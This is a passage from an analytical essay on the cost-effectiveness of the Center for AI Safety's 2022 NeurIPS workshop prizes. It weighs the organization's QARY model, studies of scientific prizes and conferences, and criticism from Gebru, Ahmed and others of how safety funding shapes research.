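|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop with $25,000 in awards | $35,000 | 250 | About 7,000 |
| Adding another $75,000 in awards | $75,000 | 110 | About 1,500 |
| Actual workshop with $100,000 in awards | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |

The last $75,000 bought less than a third of the benefit and was about a fifth as cost-effective as the first $35,000. The average cost-effectiveness of 3,300 doesn't show this difference. A funder deciding in 2022 between $25,000 and $100,000 in prizes should have used the figure for the last $75,000, which was 1,500.

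That is still nearly four times the figure for the Trojan challenge. Under the model, the extra money did some good, but CAIS could have found better uses for it. For example, the analysts estimated that a $50,000 competition on power aversion (making AI systems less inclined to seek power) would produce 490 QARYs.

The estimate for the power aversion prize mostly reflects the analysts' opinion of the topic. They copied the Trojan challenge, cut the awards by $15,000 and switched to a topic they rated at 100 instead of 10, which raised the estimated benefit from 26 QARYs to 490. A funder who thought Trojans mattered more than power aversion would get the opposite ranking from the same formula.

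The estimate for the social, 29,000 per $1 million, is far higher than any other, but a funder could not simply move $75,000 into socials, because a second or third party at the same conference would attract many of the same people. CAIS made a similar point and did not conclude that it should give up workshops and prizes. With a large budget, it would probably want to run several kinds of event.

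The figure for the cheaper workshop is a guess. In the model, money affects the benefit only by changing how many people take part. The analysts set this relationship informally, based on what organizers told them about attendance at the actual budget and on their own intuition for other budgets. The Center for AI Safety told readers to treat estimates for other budgets with "healthy skepticism". It is plausible that each extra dollar of prize money attracts fewer people than the last, but the 110 QARYs could easily be 50 or 200.

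The model also treats the people attracted by the last $75,000 as identical to everyone else. The extra money was worth more than 1,500 per $1 million if it attracted outsiders who would not have looked at a safety workshop for less, but close to nothing if it attracted robustness researchers who had a finished paper and a choice of workshops. The analysts had no data on this, and they did not separate the best-paper prizes from those for x-risk analyses.

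The 250 QARYs are not the value of a workshop without prizes either, because the cheaper version still has $25,000 in awards. Some of that version's benefit comes from attendees who submitted nothing and presumably came for the talks.

### Objections and replies

CAIS published the model and its code and posted the results on online forums, where several readers examined them closely. One objected that the estimates depended heavily on how many people each event had converted to more relevant research, and that CAIS had not explained where those numbers came from. The analysts replied with the calculation for the 107 papers. They agreed that the process was far from perfect, said they would want to survey participants before and after future events, and accepted that better methods might contradict their current figures.

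The reader was not satisfied, because CAIS had explained how it combined the organizers' beliefs but not why the organizers held them. This criticism of the published figures seems right to me, though an organization may still find it useful to write down its staff's intuitions and work out what they imply.

The analysts also argued that the ranking of the three events depended little on conversions. The assumed shift in relevance differed between events by a factor of only about two, while cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20 and average seniority by about seven. But this holds only if the shifts were that similar, and the evidence for that is the same set of impressions. As the reader pointed out, the ranking would change if workshops converted a hundred times as many people as socials, or the reverse.

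Another reader ran the code and questioned the result for the social. CAIS had assumed that the social raised the average relevance of attendees' research from 0.206 to 0.257, a 25 percent increase. That works out at about half a QARY per attendee, for about $15 each. The reader found this surprising and asked whether CAIS knew of a particularly valuable collaboration that had started there.

The line of code behind the increase adds up 20.6 points of relevance and divides them among 400 attendees, although the model's average attendance is only about 312. Twenty of those points, and so nearly all of the social's estimated value, come from a single term, which may represent a one-in-five chance that one person took up a topic rated at 100.

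The same objection applies to the workshop. The reader's figures imply an average gain of 0.6 QARYs per participant, or about seven months of a scientist's work. That is a lot to expect when some participants had watched only one talk online, even if most people gained nothing and a few gained a great deal.

CAIS tested how much its results depended on its assumptions. The workshop's result stayed fairly stable under moderate changes to wages, working hours or the mix of senior and junior entrants, but not under changes to the relevance ratings. CAIS found that two plausible views about which topics matter could produce results more than a thousand times apart, so the 3,300 figure is not precise even to the nearest power of ten.

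### Costs to reputation

The formula has no term for harm to the field's reputation. Large prizes might make some researchers think that safety funders were buying interest in their cause, or that people who wrote about existential risk did it for the money. A sponsor's disgrace could have a similar effect. The model would leave these researchers out because they would not be among the 570 participants.

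*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 essay by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds such programs, says they can do harm by misrepresenting important ideas, alienating people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, and giving influence to people who make the field worse. The author thinks the benefits have probably been much larger overall, but this is a personal judgment, not a calculation.

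If the workshop's estimated benefit is equivalent to four people joining for life, putting off just four similar people for life would cancel it. Thousands of researchers attend NeurIPS, and under CAIS's weights one skeptical professor could outweigh dozens of enthusiastic students. There is no evidence that the prizes put off even one such person, but nobody has looked systematically.

### Surveys since 2023

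CAIS does not appear to have published a before-and-after survey of the workshop's participants, but it did survey people about some of its other work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), a review of its year. Of the laboratories that answered a survey about its free computing cluster, 70 percent said their project would not have been possible at its current scope without the cluster. After a workshop on law and AI safety for 20 people, 91 percent of respondents said it had been very useful for meeting collaborators. For its 2023 socials at ICML and NeurIPS, CAIS reported only attendance, which was roughly 300 researchers at each.

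The lack of follow-up is a pity, because the analysts had recommended a better method than a survey. Future evaluations would compare participants' research before and after an event with that of a control group. If the model is right, about 59 percent of the workshop's discounted benefit should have occurred by December 2026, four years after the event, so an evaluator would not have to wait for results.

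In a broader survey in 2023, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. A quarter listed a university group, 20 percent the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, and 12 percent conferences run by the effective altruism movement. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* has a table of 27 commonly named influences, some named by only five people. None is a machine learning conference workshop or paper prize.

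This is weak evidence against the prizes. The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and the workshop took place at the end of that period. Coefficient Giving found some respondents through the organizations it was evaluating, and people may have thought first of programs it funded because it ran the survey. A vision researcher who moved a small part of their work toward safety would probably not have received the survey. If the workshop converted only four people, they could easily be missing from a sample of 329.

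Estimates like CAIS's remain unusual. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a 2025 online discussion, contributors tried to explain why AI safety had no equivalent of GiveWell, a well-known charity evaluator. One wrote that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, uses cost-effectiveness estimates when it investigates where to give. Others pointed to a few evaluations of particular organizations.

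A comparison with a control group would also have trouble detecting an effect as small as the one CAIS assumed. Suppose an evaluator followed 400 authors from the ML Safety Workshop and 400 from a similar workshop without large prizes, and about 30 percent of each group later worked on safety. Chance alone could produce a gap of six percentage points, while CAIS's estimate implies a gap of less than one. The evaluator could rule out a large effect but could not distinguish CAIS's estimate from zero. The evaluator would have to ask participants whether the workshop had changed their plans, and after four years many would struggle to separate the workshop's influence from everything else that drew people into AI safety at the time.

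## What research on other sciences says about prizes and conference travel

### Illustration: what a $5,000 award is worth in advance

A researcher deciding whether to work for a prize has to weigh its size against the chance of winning. If a workshop gives ten $5,000 awards and receives 100 papers, each with four authors and an equal chance of winning, the expected prize is $500 per paper, or $125 per author. These numbers are close to those of the 2022 best-paper fund.

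The work costs much more. CAIS's estimate of the cost of funding a PhD student works out to about $25 an hour. The table applies that rate to three choices a team might face, using assumed figures for the hours and the improvement in the team's chances.

| Choice | Extra work by the team | Cost of the work | Expected gain in prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a finished paper to this workshop instead of another | 2 hours | $50 | $500 |
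| Run more experiments, raising the chance of an award from 10 to 15 percent | 40 hours | $1,000 | $250 |
| Write a new paper for the workshop | 400 hours | $10,000 | $500 |

On these numbers, prize money would cover the cost only of choosing a workshop. Even a guaranteed $5,000 would cover only half the cost of the new paper.

Reputation adds to the prize's value, because the four authors have to divide the money but each can list the whole award on a CV. A student about to look for a job could reasonably care more about that line than about a $1,250 share of the cash. The $5,000 total is ordinary. Popkin's *Prizes Are Not Always a Win for Science* reports that the American Physical Society gives 78 prizes and awards and pays out about $470,500 a year, which works out to roughly $6,000 each. A physicist presumably values the society's name more than the money.

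Rethink Priorities, a research organization, reviewed six studies of cash and other rewards in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned. The results were mixed, but the reviewers concluded that prestige is usually a stronger incentive than money and that larger sums are only weakly linked to more innovation. In one of the studies, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas examined nearly 2,000 awards that the Royal Agricultural Society of England gave for farm technology between 1839 and 1939. In one of their estimates, each additional medal was associated with 8 percent more patents.

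Prestige is expensive to create, however. Jim English, who has written a book about prizes, told the consultancy McKinsey that a $50,000 prize might cost $500,000 a year to run once the sponsor pays for publicity and administration. CAIS budgeted about $10,000 beyond the awards themselves. It could rely on the reputation of NeurIPS, and $100,000 stood out at a workshop, but a new award has no past winners to give it prestige.

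Entrants in big contests often spend more in total than the prize is worth. Rethink Priorities guessed that contests with at least $100,000 in prizes typically attract two to ten times the prize amount in private money. Workshop sponsors can't take credit for most of the work behind submitted papers, because most authors would have done it anyway. If 100 papers took 400 hours each, and their authors put in $1 million of work for $50,000, that ratio of 20 to 1 would overstate how much work the sponsor attracted.

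Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of prizes at AI safety workshops, and evidence from other fields is limited. Challenge Works (2026), an organization that runs prizes, wrote in July that prizes differ too much to compare easily and that researchers still need to measure their effect on innovation.

### How much money it takes to change direction

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much it costs to get scientists to change topics. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the medical research in the United States, mostly lets scientists propose their own topics but also sets aside money for topics it chooses. Myers compared the text of these targeted calls with scientists' earlier papers, giving most weight to rare terms that appeared often in both, and looked at who applied.

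Scientists applied mainly to calls close to their existing work. Being in the top 1 percent for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on whether they applied as being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). More money also attracted more applicants, but it mattered far less than similarity.

Myers estimates that getting a scientist to change research topic by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, takes about four times as much funding. The abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the figure as an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is not a large change, as an example in Myers's online appendix shows. He imagines a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same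 animals would be a close next project, while a vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV would be a project at the average distance. The virologist would need roughly four times the grant to find the HIV project as attractive as the dengue one.

An extra $1 million is ten times everything CAIS offered at the workshop, but the comparison probably exaggerates how hard it is to get machine learning researchers to change subjects. Biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000 apiece, whereas a machine learning researcher can usually use the same software and computers for a new subject. NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill gaps, so they may have been paying for topics that scientists particularly disliked. Unlike a workshop paper, an NIH grant also commits someone to years of work.

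The finding that a topic's similarity to researchers' existing work matters much more than money is more likely to apply to machine learning. If it does, a safety prize will mostly attract people whose work is already close to safety, such as robustness researchers. Small shifts in their research could still be useful, and CAIS assumed only a small one when it credited the Trojan challenge with shifting 2 percent of entrants' research. But Myers found that even small shifts were expensive, which is a reason to doubt that an expected prize of $500 would produce a lasting one.

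A prize is an even weaker incentive because, unlike NIH money, it arrives after most of the research is done, and most workshop authors never win one. But Myers found that targeted calls seemed to attract more productive scientists, possibly enough to make up for the extra cost. A prize might do the same if good researchers are confident of winning, but those researchers are also the most likely to be established already.

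### Entrants to prizewinning topics

The most encouraging evidence for prize givers comes from Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*. They linked 405 prizes, awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, to 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. They counted a topic as prizewinning if the winner had published at least ten papers on it.

For each of these topics they chose five others in the same discipline that had not won a prize but had grown in the same way over the previous ten years. They matched the topics on six measures, among them the number of papers, citations, people already working on the topic and new entrants. For each measure they then calculated

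Δₜ = log(Yₜ) − log(Ỹₜ)

where Yₜ is the figure for the prizewinning topic t years after the prize and Ỹₜ is the average for its five matches. If the prize made no difference, Δₜ should stay near zero. For new entrants it reached 0.3129 after ten years. Since e^0.3129 − 1 = 0.367, prizewinning topics were gaining 36.7 percent more new entrants than their matches, or about 137 for every 100. Nearly half of these entrants, 46.3 percent, were rookies whose first publication was on the topic. Prizewinning topics also retained 55 percent more of the scientists already there.

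Jin and colleagues report a statistical association and do not claim that the prizes caused the growth. A prize committee may know from conversations and unpublished results that a topic is about to grow quickly, which ten years of publication counts would not show. About 40 percent of the prizewinning topics did not outgrow their matches. Rethink Priorities wrote of "huge positive effects" and put a lot of weight on them, which overstates the evidence.

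In this sample, Jin and colleagues found that cash was associated with only 1.9 percent more growth in citations, after controlling for other features of the prizes. The age of the research mattered more. When the honored work was one standard deviation more recent, the extra growth in new scientists was 13.8 percent larger. Prizes limited to one discipline also did somewhat better. A workshop prize has both advantages, since it rewards new papers in a single field.

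The workshop awards have the great disadvantage of being obscure. The prizes in the sample, which include the Wolf Prize and the Turing Award, were all well enough known for Wikipedia to list them, and their winners had built up a body of work on the topic. Ten small awards for short papers on subjects as different as Go programs and image filters give outsiders much less reason to think that a field has become established.

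In *Steering Science with Prizes*, Clancy explains why a prize's fame could matter so much. A new topic is a risky career choice until enough people work on it to review and cite one another's papers. A prize that everybody recognizes can help researchers guess which topics others will choose. Few people outside AI safety had reason to follow a first-time workshop, and unless it was held a second time, its award had little chance of becoming better known.

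Prizes can also draw attention away from neighboring work. Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart found that scientists working on topics close to a prizewinner's received fewer citations afterwards. According to Rethink Priorities, the winner's gains made up for these losses only in fields that had previously attracted few citations. In 2022, that description probably fit alignment but not adversarial robustness.

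All of these are recognition prizes, which the National Academies' *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests* defines as awards for past achievements. The workshop's best-paper award was a partial exception because authors had some time to respond to it.

The closest evidence on contests with a set task comes from the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles run by the US military's research agency. Sigurdson compared scientists who took part with similar people who did not, more than 1,600 in all. Over the next ten years, participants had 31 percent more distinct co-authors per year and worked more often with people from other disciplines. But a team spends many months building a vehicle, which gives its members more time to form ties than workshop authors have.

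Outsiders can do well in contests. Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 scientific problems posted on a website with more than 12,000 scientists, and found that people were more likely to solve a problem if it lay far from their own field. This is a reason to prefer contests like the Inverse Scaling Prize to best-paper awards.

Two studies also compare ways of dividing prize money. In a software contest with 184 participants and up to $15,000 in prizes, Graff Zivin and Lyons got more novel work by giving everything to one winner than by rewarding several. Hofstetter and colleagues found the same in single contests, but people who won nothing made less effort the next time. For a one-time workshop, this slightly favors a single large award, although a newcomer might not compete for a 1 percent chance of $50,000.

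### What winning does for the winner

A prize could help people who are already successful without changing what anyone studies. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) used appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which gives established biomedical researchers large budgets for five years at a time, to test whether scientists who gain status get more credit for work of the same quality. The sociologist Robert Merton had called this the Matthew effect.

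They followed 424 new HHMI investigators and drew their comparison group from 2,375 scientists who had won early-career prizes in the same fields. They focused on papers the investigators had published before their appointment, because a later honor can't improve a paper that already exists. They paired 3,636 of these papers with similar ones from the comparison group. The papers in each pair came from the same journal and year, had similar numbers of authors, and had collected citations at almost the same rate.

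The appointment made little difference to most of the papers. The clear exception was papers from the year just before it, which gained 24 more citations over ten years than their twins' average of 68. The boost was larger for younger and less eminent winners, for novel papers and for papers in less prestigious journals, where readers had less evidence of quality.

A student's new four-page workshop paper fits that description well, so an award could bring it some extra readers. But HHMI investigators belong to an elite that their whole profession recognizes, and they add the institute's name to their affiliation, so a workshop award probably has a much smaller effect than 24 citations. Any gain would benefit the winner without reflecting new safety research.

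Azoulay and colleagues also showed that a loose comparison can exaggerate the value of winning. In papers written after the appointment, HHMI investigators had a clear advantage over scientists matched mainly on past success. That advantage shrank by more than a third when both papers in a pair had to come from the same journal. Judging workshop prizes by the winners' later publications could exaggerate the prizes' value in the same way.

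Winning a top prize may reduce a person's output. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran compared winners of the Fields Medal, the leading prize in mathematics, with contenders whose early work was similarly brilliant. The two groups published at similar rates until the award, after which the medalists published less and spent more time on unfamiliar subjects. A doctoral student with a $1,250 share of a workshop award doesn't have the freedom to experiment like that, so workshop awards probably don't reduce output in the same way. But the study does show that winners don't always stay with the subject that won them the prize.

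This comparison also leaves out any effort that the medal inspired in advance. Mathematicians know about the Fields Medal long before they could win it, and contenders who lost may have worked just as hard for it as the winners. Comparing winners of a workshop award with the runners-up could likewise show the effect of winning, but not whether the offer of a prize had changed what everyone worked on.

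Newer research has not settled what prizes do for careers. *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (2024) compares prizewinners with matched scientists and finds that winners more often enter research areas new to them. Its comparison of more and less prestigious prizes does not support a Matthew effect. *Analysis of Collaboration in CS Prizewinning with a Nobel-Turing Comparison* (2025), which covers 125 computer science prizes and 5,416 winners, cites earlier work finding that winning one prize made winning another more likely.

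Most of this evidence concerns people much further along in their careers than a typical workshop author. In a paper on prize design, Angeli counts only three of the top 99 scientific prizes as aimed at early-career scientists.

Even expert judges have trouble identifying the papers that will become influential. *CausalCite* (2023) compares 74 best papers from ten leading AI conferences with 370 others from the same conferences and years. It reports a correlation of 0.348 between winning and a paper's later influence, as estimated from citations. For "test of time" awards, which conferences give to older papers, the correlation was 0.639. Workshops review papers less thoroughly, so their choices are probably even less reliable. A sponsor could wait a few years and reward the papers that had proved influential, but by then most students would have chosen their field.

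### Meeting in person

The evidence on attendance is stronger, partly because researchers could study a cancelled conference. In August 2012, the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans because of a hurricane, less than 48 hours before it was due to start. The association had already published the program, so researchers knew who would have attended and which papers they would have presented.

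de Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, used the cancellation to estimate what a conference does for a paper. With data on 29,142 articles, they used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Presenting an article at the conference raised its chance of receiving a citation within four years by five percentage points. In an earlier version, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2016) also found 15 to 17 extra downloads within two years.

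In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin tracked collaboration among 17,467 political scientists, using a similar conference in the Midwest for comparison. The cancellation made people 16 percent less likely to write a paper with another participant, and the loss was in collaborations between institutions. Papers by people who met at a conference also appeared in journals ranked about five places higher on average. The cancelled meeting was also a job fair, which complicates the result because some people lost interviews too.

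In *Collocation and Scientific Collaboration*, Boudreau and colleagues describe an experiment they ran at Harvard Medical School. They invited researchers to an event about a new grant and randomly assigned them to rooms for discussion. Sharing a room made two people almost 70 percent more likely to apply for the grant together, although the chance for any pair remained small. Unlike most people at a conference workshop, the participants had a grant they could apply for as soon as they met.

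Newcomers may have the most to gain from attending. *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (Chai and Freeman, 2019) studied the Gordon Research Conferences, a series of small scientific meetings, and found that attendees who had not collaborated within the conference before became more likely to do so. People also learn about work they had not been looking for. According to AiScholar's *Do scientific meetings matter* (2023), Teplitskiy and colleagues found that attendees were more likely to cite work from talks they could see in person than from sessions they couldn't attend, even if they had not planned to hear those talks.

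These effects are useful, but none of them involves researchers changing subject. A conference could help safety researchers find co-authors and readers without bringing anyone new into the field. The results also come mostly from in-person meetings, so they offer little support for spending $100,000 on a workshop held online. Machine learning researchers usually post their papers online before presenting them, so a conference may add fewer readers than it does in political science.

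The gains are also modest for the price. If the five-point increase applied to AI safety, a funder would have to send 20 people with papers to a conference to get one more paper cited. Wybitul's trip to ICML cost $2,300, so 20 such trips would cost $46,000, nearly as much as the whole best-paper fund of 2022. If half of the 20 would have gone anyway, the cost per additional cited paper doubles. Better collaborations might be worth more than the citations, but LSE (2023), in a blog post on what people learn at conferences, called the evidence on their benefits limited and uneven.

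None of these studies tests travel grants, but a trial would be fairly easy to arrange. Campos and colleagues mention CeMENT, a mentoring workshop for female assistant professors, which economists evaluated in a randomized trial. A safety funder with more suitable applicants than it can fund could likewise award its travel grants by lottery and follow everyone who applied. If half of the unsuccessful applicants attended anyway and nearly all of the successful ones did, a few dozen people would be enough to show that the grants increased attendance. Detecting a five-percentage-point difference in the share who later worked on safety would take more than a thousand people in each group.

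## What recipients, critics and defenders said about the money

Nine days before the ML Safety Workshop, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru criticized its prizes in a Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). Gebru had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models and says that Google fired her over it. Her essay is mostly about effective altruism and its donors, with only two sentences on the workshop. She wrote that the event's publicity named the FTX Future Fund as its sponsor. Hendrycks had not named a sponsor in his forum announcement, so her essay is probably the best evidence from the time that the fund had agreed to pay for the event.

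### How unusual the sum was

Gebru described the whole $100,000 as money for best papers, and wrote that she had not come across such a sum "in any academic discipline". The sum was certainly exceptional for a workshop, but only $50,000 of it was for best papers, and ten papers shared that amount.

The total was unremarkable compared with the prize money awarded in whole disciplines. The American Physical Society gives out more than four times as much every year, and the Turing Award in computing alone pays far more than $100,000.

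### Whether research follows the money

Gebru also argued that "research priorities follow the funding". In her account, donors connected with effective altruism had steered AI toward preventing a hypothetical catastrophe, while companies released products that hurt marginalized people in the present. Her main examples were the companies OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI, which she blamed for starting a race to build ever larger language models, began in 2015 with $1 billion in commitments from backers including Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. Anthropic had raised $704 million, most of it, she wrote, from effective altruist billionaires such as Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried.

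The workshop's prizes came to about one seven-thousandth of what Anthropic had raised, so they are a small part of this argument. They matter mainly as an example of the same donors' money reaching academic researchers.

Myers found that money moves scientists to new topics, though at a high price, which gives the general claim some support. CAIS also hoped its prizes would change what authors worked on, so Gebru and the organizers expected the same kind of effect but disagreed about whether it was good. If the prizes changed nothing, the donors wasted their money but did not do the harm she feared. The organizers later guessed that about two of 107 papers existed because of the workshop. If that is roughly right, the event barely affected the field's priorities.

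The workshop is weaker evidence for Gebru's claim that safety money makes present-day harms worse. She complained in Wired that companies were removing safety features from image generators, and she criticized StabilityAI, which released Stable Diffusion. One of the winning papers was about how easily users could get around Stable Diffusion's safety filter. Hendrycks and Mazeika had also asked researchers to avoid speeding up AI in general, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the prizes encouraged a race.

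The call for papers, however, had no obvious place for research on discrimination, one of the harms Gebru cared about most. Someone who had measured racial bias in hiring software would have had to present the bias as a problem of robustness or alignment. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a similar gap in the wider field. Many safety researchers would probably agree that AI safety covers any work aimed at reducing harm from AI, but in practice researchers often treat bias, misinformation and concentrated power as marginal or outside the field. A sponsor with this narrower view can offer a "safety" prize that much of the work on AI's harms cannot win.

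Gebru's argument is more convincing when applied to many payments together. She mentioned grants for recruiting students at major universities and courses on AI safety at places like Stanford. A student might take such a course, join a campus group and then see a large prize at NeurIPS, and each would make the subject look like a more promising career. Even a good evaluation of one workshop could miss that combined effect.

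### Replies on the Effective Altruism Forum

Someone reposted the essay on the forum and suggested a database of misinformation about effective altruism in large news outlets. One commenter called this a bad idea because rebutting such articles would waste time. The commenter considered the articles bad-faith attacks that careful readers would see through, and thought the movement should concentrate on being correct.

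A second commenter accepted the argument in Gebru's earlier paper that existing AI systems harm marginalized communities, but thought she was wrong to believe that investors' financial interests had taken over the safety research they funded. The commenter wrote that the best way to disprove that belief would be to work on the problems she had raised, including the exploitation of workers who prepare training data and the use of language models for propaganda. The commenter would not have missed language models if developers had kept them as research experiments.

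This reply is better than the first, but if safety funders had to take on those problems to show their independence, a prize limited to robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety would do little to help. None of the commenters discussed the $100,000 or asked what it had bought.

### Prizes as a way of building a community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University began a study in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's Future Fund was growing quickly. The resulting paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, appeared in the journal First Monday in 2024. An epistemic culture is a community's way of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. Ahmed said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the podcast Overthink, that the team started with the fund and looked at who did AI safety work. They found people from computer science, engineering,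 statistics, mathematics, physics and philosophy, many of whom had read the same few books and blogs.

According to UC Santa Cruz (2025), which hosted a talk by Ahmed, the study treats prize competitions as one of four places where this community forms, along with career advice and web forums, forecasting, and safety research itself. Ahmed argues that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

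If she is right, a prize can matter even when it leads to little new research, because entrants read what the community reads, write in terms its members recognize and ask its experts for approval. The x-risk analysis fits this description closely, since Hendrycks referred authors to two background pieces he had helped write. The study describes how the community works but does not estimate how many entrants took up the community's ideas or would have found them anyway.

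Jacob Metcalf, who studies AI at the research institute Data & Society, made a stronger claim in a discussion with Ahmed and others. He described a "funnel" that uses money to pull scientists into one ideology (Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). He said effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress, a hundred times the workshop's prize money. (Longtermists give great weight to the distant future.) The workshop's best-paper awards do not seem to have worked very well as a funnel, because four of the five known winning teams already had experience in AI safety.

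Ahmed told Overthink that the community's ideas would not have reached the public so quickly without hundreds of millions of dollars from its philanthropies. She also said that ChatGPT had made many skeptics suddenly worried about AI. The effects of the money and of ChatGPT are hard to separate because ChatGPT appeared in the same month that FTX failed. Her team had wondered what their study would be worth if the community fell apart within a year, but the community kept growing after losing one of its largest donors. It therefore did not depend on that donor alone. Other funders had stepped in by then, so its growth is poor evidence that money was unimportant.

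In Ahmed's opinion, safety philanthropists use universities and the media in the way people designed them to be used, and their success shows how fragile these institutions were. She does not say that the philanthropists have distorted them. As an early precedent, she mentions that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, said he came up with the term "artificial intelligence" when he wanted money from the Rockefeller Foundation. Ahmed thinks this shows that AI has involved hype from the beginning, though a defender of the prizes could take it as a sign that there is nothing improper about philanthropists helping a new field get started.

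At a workshop at Stanford, Ahmed argued that shared beliefs had made the community's field-building "enviably effective". *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, says those shared beliefs also risk excluding outsiders. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who works in the field and co-wrote the paper that probably won Casper's 2022 award, raised the same risk at the workshop. He showed that the formal arguments for taking AI safety seriously are also arguments for involving more people in how developers build and use AI.

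### The organizers' case

In a 2022 series of essays on what they called pragmatic AI safety, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside wrote that the machine learning community was unusually good at technical problems because its members break distant goals into small problems, measure progress and have to persuade anonymous reviewers. They wanted the community to apply the same habits to safety, so that someone could make useful progress on detecting anomalies without first accepting a theory about the end of the world.

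A workshop with peer review and best-paper awards suits this plan because it gives researchers things they already want, such as a publication, an audience and a line on a CV. Hendrycks also had to explain the plan to effective altruists, and in his forum post *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* he told them how conferences and workshops operate. Machine learning researchers would hardly have needed that explanation, so the post was partly an appeal to people who knew about existential risk but not about NeurIPS.

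The x-risk analyses fit the plan less well. If researchers will do useful safety work for ordinary academic rewards, a funder does not need to pay them to discuss human extinction. The 2021 paper *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Hendrycks wrote with three colleagues, had limited such discussion. According to the essays, much of its academic audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". A year later, the workshop's organizers offered $50,000 for that discussion. Perhaps they thought the audience had changed, or that money would make it more receptive.

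Academics were wary at the time. The AI professor David Krueger said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most of them considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared the feeling to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A prize at NeurIPS could ease this suspicion by making the subject look normal, but it could also confirm it, since people are rightly wary of being paid to consider a belief.

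This argument for prizes is weaker now than in 2022. Saphra calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" with plenty of students, and applications to the MATS training program have grown about twentyfold in three years. Someone who wants to enter the field today is more likely to need a supervisor or a place on a program than an incentive to apply.

The organizers also reply that attracting newcomers was never the only aim. CAIS writes that it wants to support the existing research community as well as make it easier for others to join. Paying an experienced safety researcher $5,000 is not a failure by that standard. The prize still has to help the researcher do something, though, and because the paper is already finished, it does so only if the winner uses the money or prestige for further research.

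Some people who like prizes in general would probably have reservations about this one. *AI safety prizes*, a later forum post, recommends prizes for problems where judges can easily check a solution, such as a mathematical proof. Judges cannot check an x-risk analysis that way. The post also warns that a large prize may pull people away from more important work, and that entrants will exploit badly written conditions for winning.

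Judges may also favor their own side without meaning to. In March 2023, a reader asked Open Philanthropy to use a wider range of judges for an essay contest about AI. Jason Schukraft, replying for the organizers in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, shared the concern about groupthink. He expected most entries to come from people who already thought like Open Philanthropy's staff, and feared that the staff might miss an excellent point in an unfamiliar style. The workshop's judges could have missed such points for the same reason.

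### What recipients have said

None of the known winners seems to have said publicly whether the prizes affected their choice of research, and the workshop's reviewers don't seem to have discussed the money either. AE Studio mentioned its award to attract clients, and other winners list theirs among their honors. Few people write about why they entered a workshop, so the winners' silence is not evidence for either side. Travel-grant recipients have said little more. Wybitul's account of his trip to ICML is unusual because it explains what the money paid for, and he wrote it to raise funds.

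Ahmed told Hendrix that computer science professors had used Future Fund money to buy themselves out of teaching for a semester. She said they thought of it as "just a grant" and did not look into the ideas behind it. She considers this a problem because researchers may help a movement without realizing it. Their attitude could equally mean that they took the money and kept their own opinions. Ahmed's account is second-hand, and the professors, who were not the workshop prize winners, might describe it differently.

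In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who both know the field well, asked why academics who study language were taking up mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out step by step how a neural network produces its answers. They answered, "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." This is partly a joke, and it concerns the subject as a whole, not prizes, but they treat money as one of several ordinary attractions. Transformer quotes the passage in describing how demand for advisors pushed some academics toward the subject.

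Hendrycks, who announced the workshop's prizes, has made a similar complaint about other funders. He called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". In at least this case, he agrees with Gebru that funders can start research fashions.

Entrants to the Future Fund's own contest, on its assumptions about AI, had more reason to complain. The contest was due to run until December 23, 2022. After FTX failed, an update to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* told participants that the fund was very unlikely to pay and suggested they save their work for Open Philanthropy's contest the following year. Some may already have spent weeks on their essays. Workshop authors risked less because most could use the same paper elsewhere.

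### Company money at the same conferences

Companies have sponsored machine learning conferences for much longer than AI safety funders have, and on a larger scale. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. They found that at least two large technology companies had been top-level sponsors of NeurIPS every year since 2015, and more than five in some recent years. Google had sponsored the first three FAccT conferences, which are about the social effects of computing.

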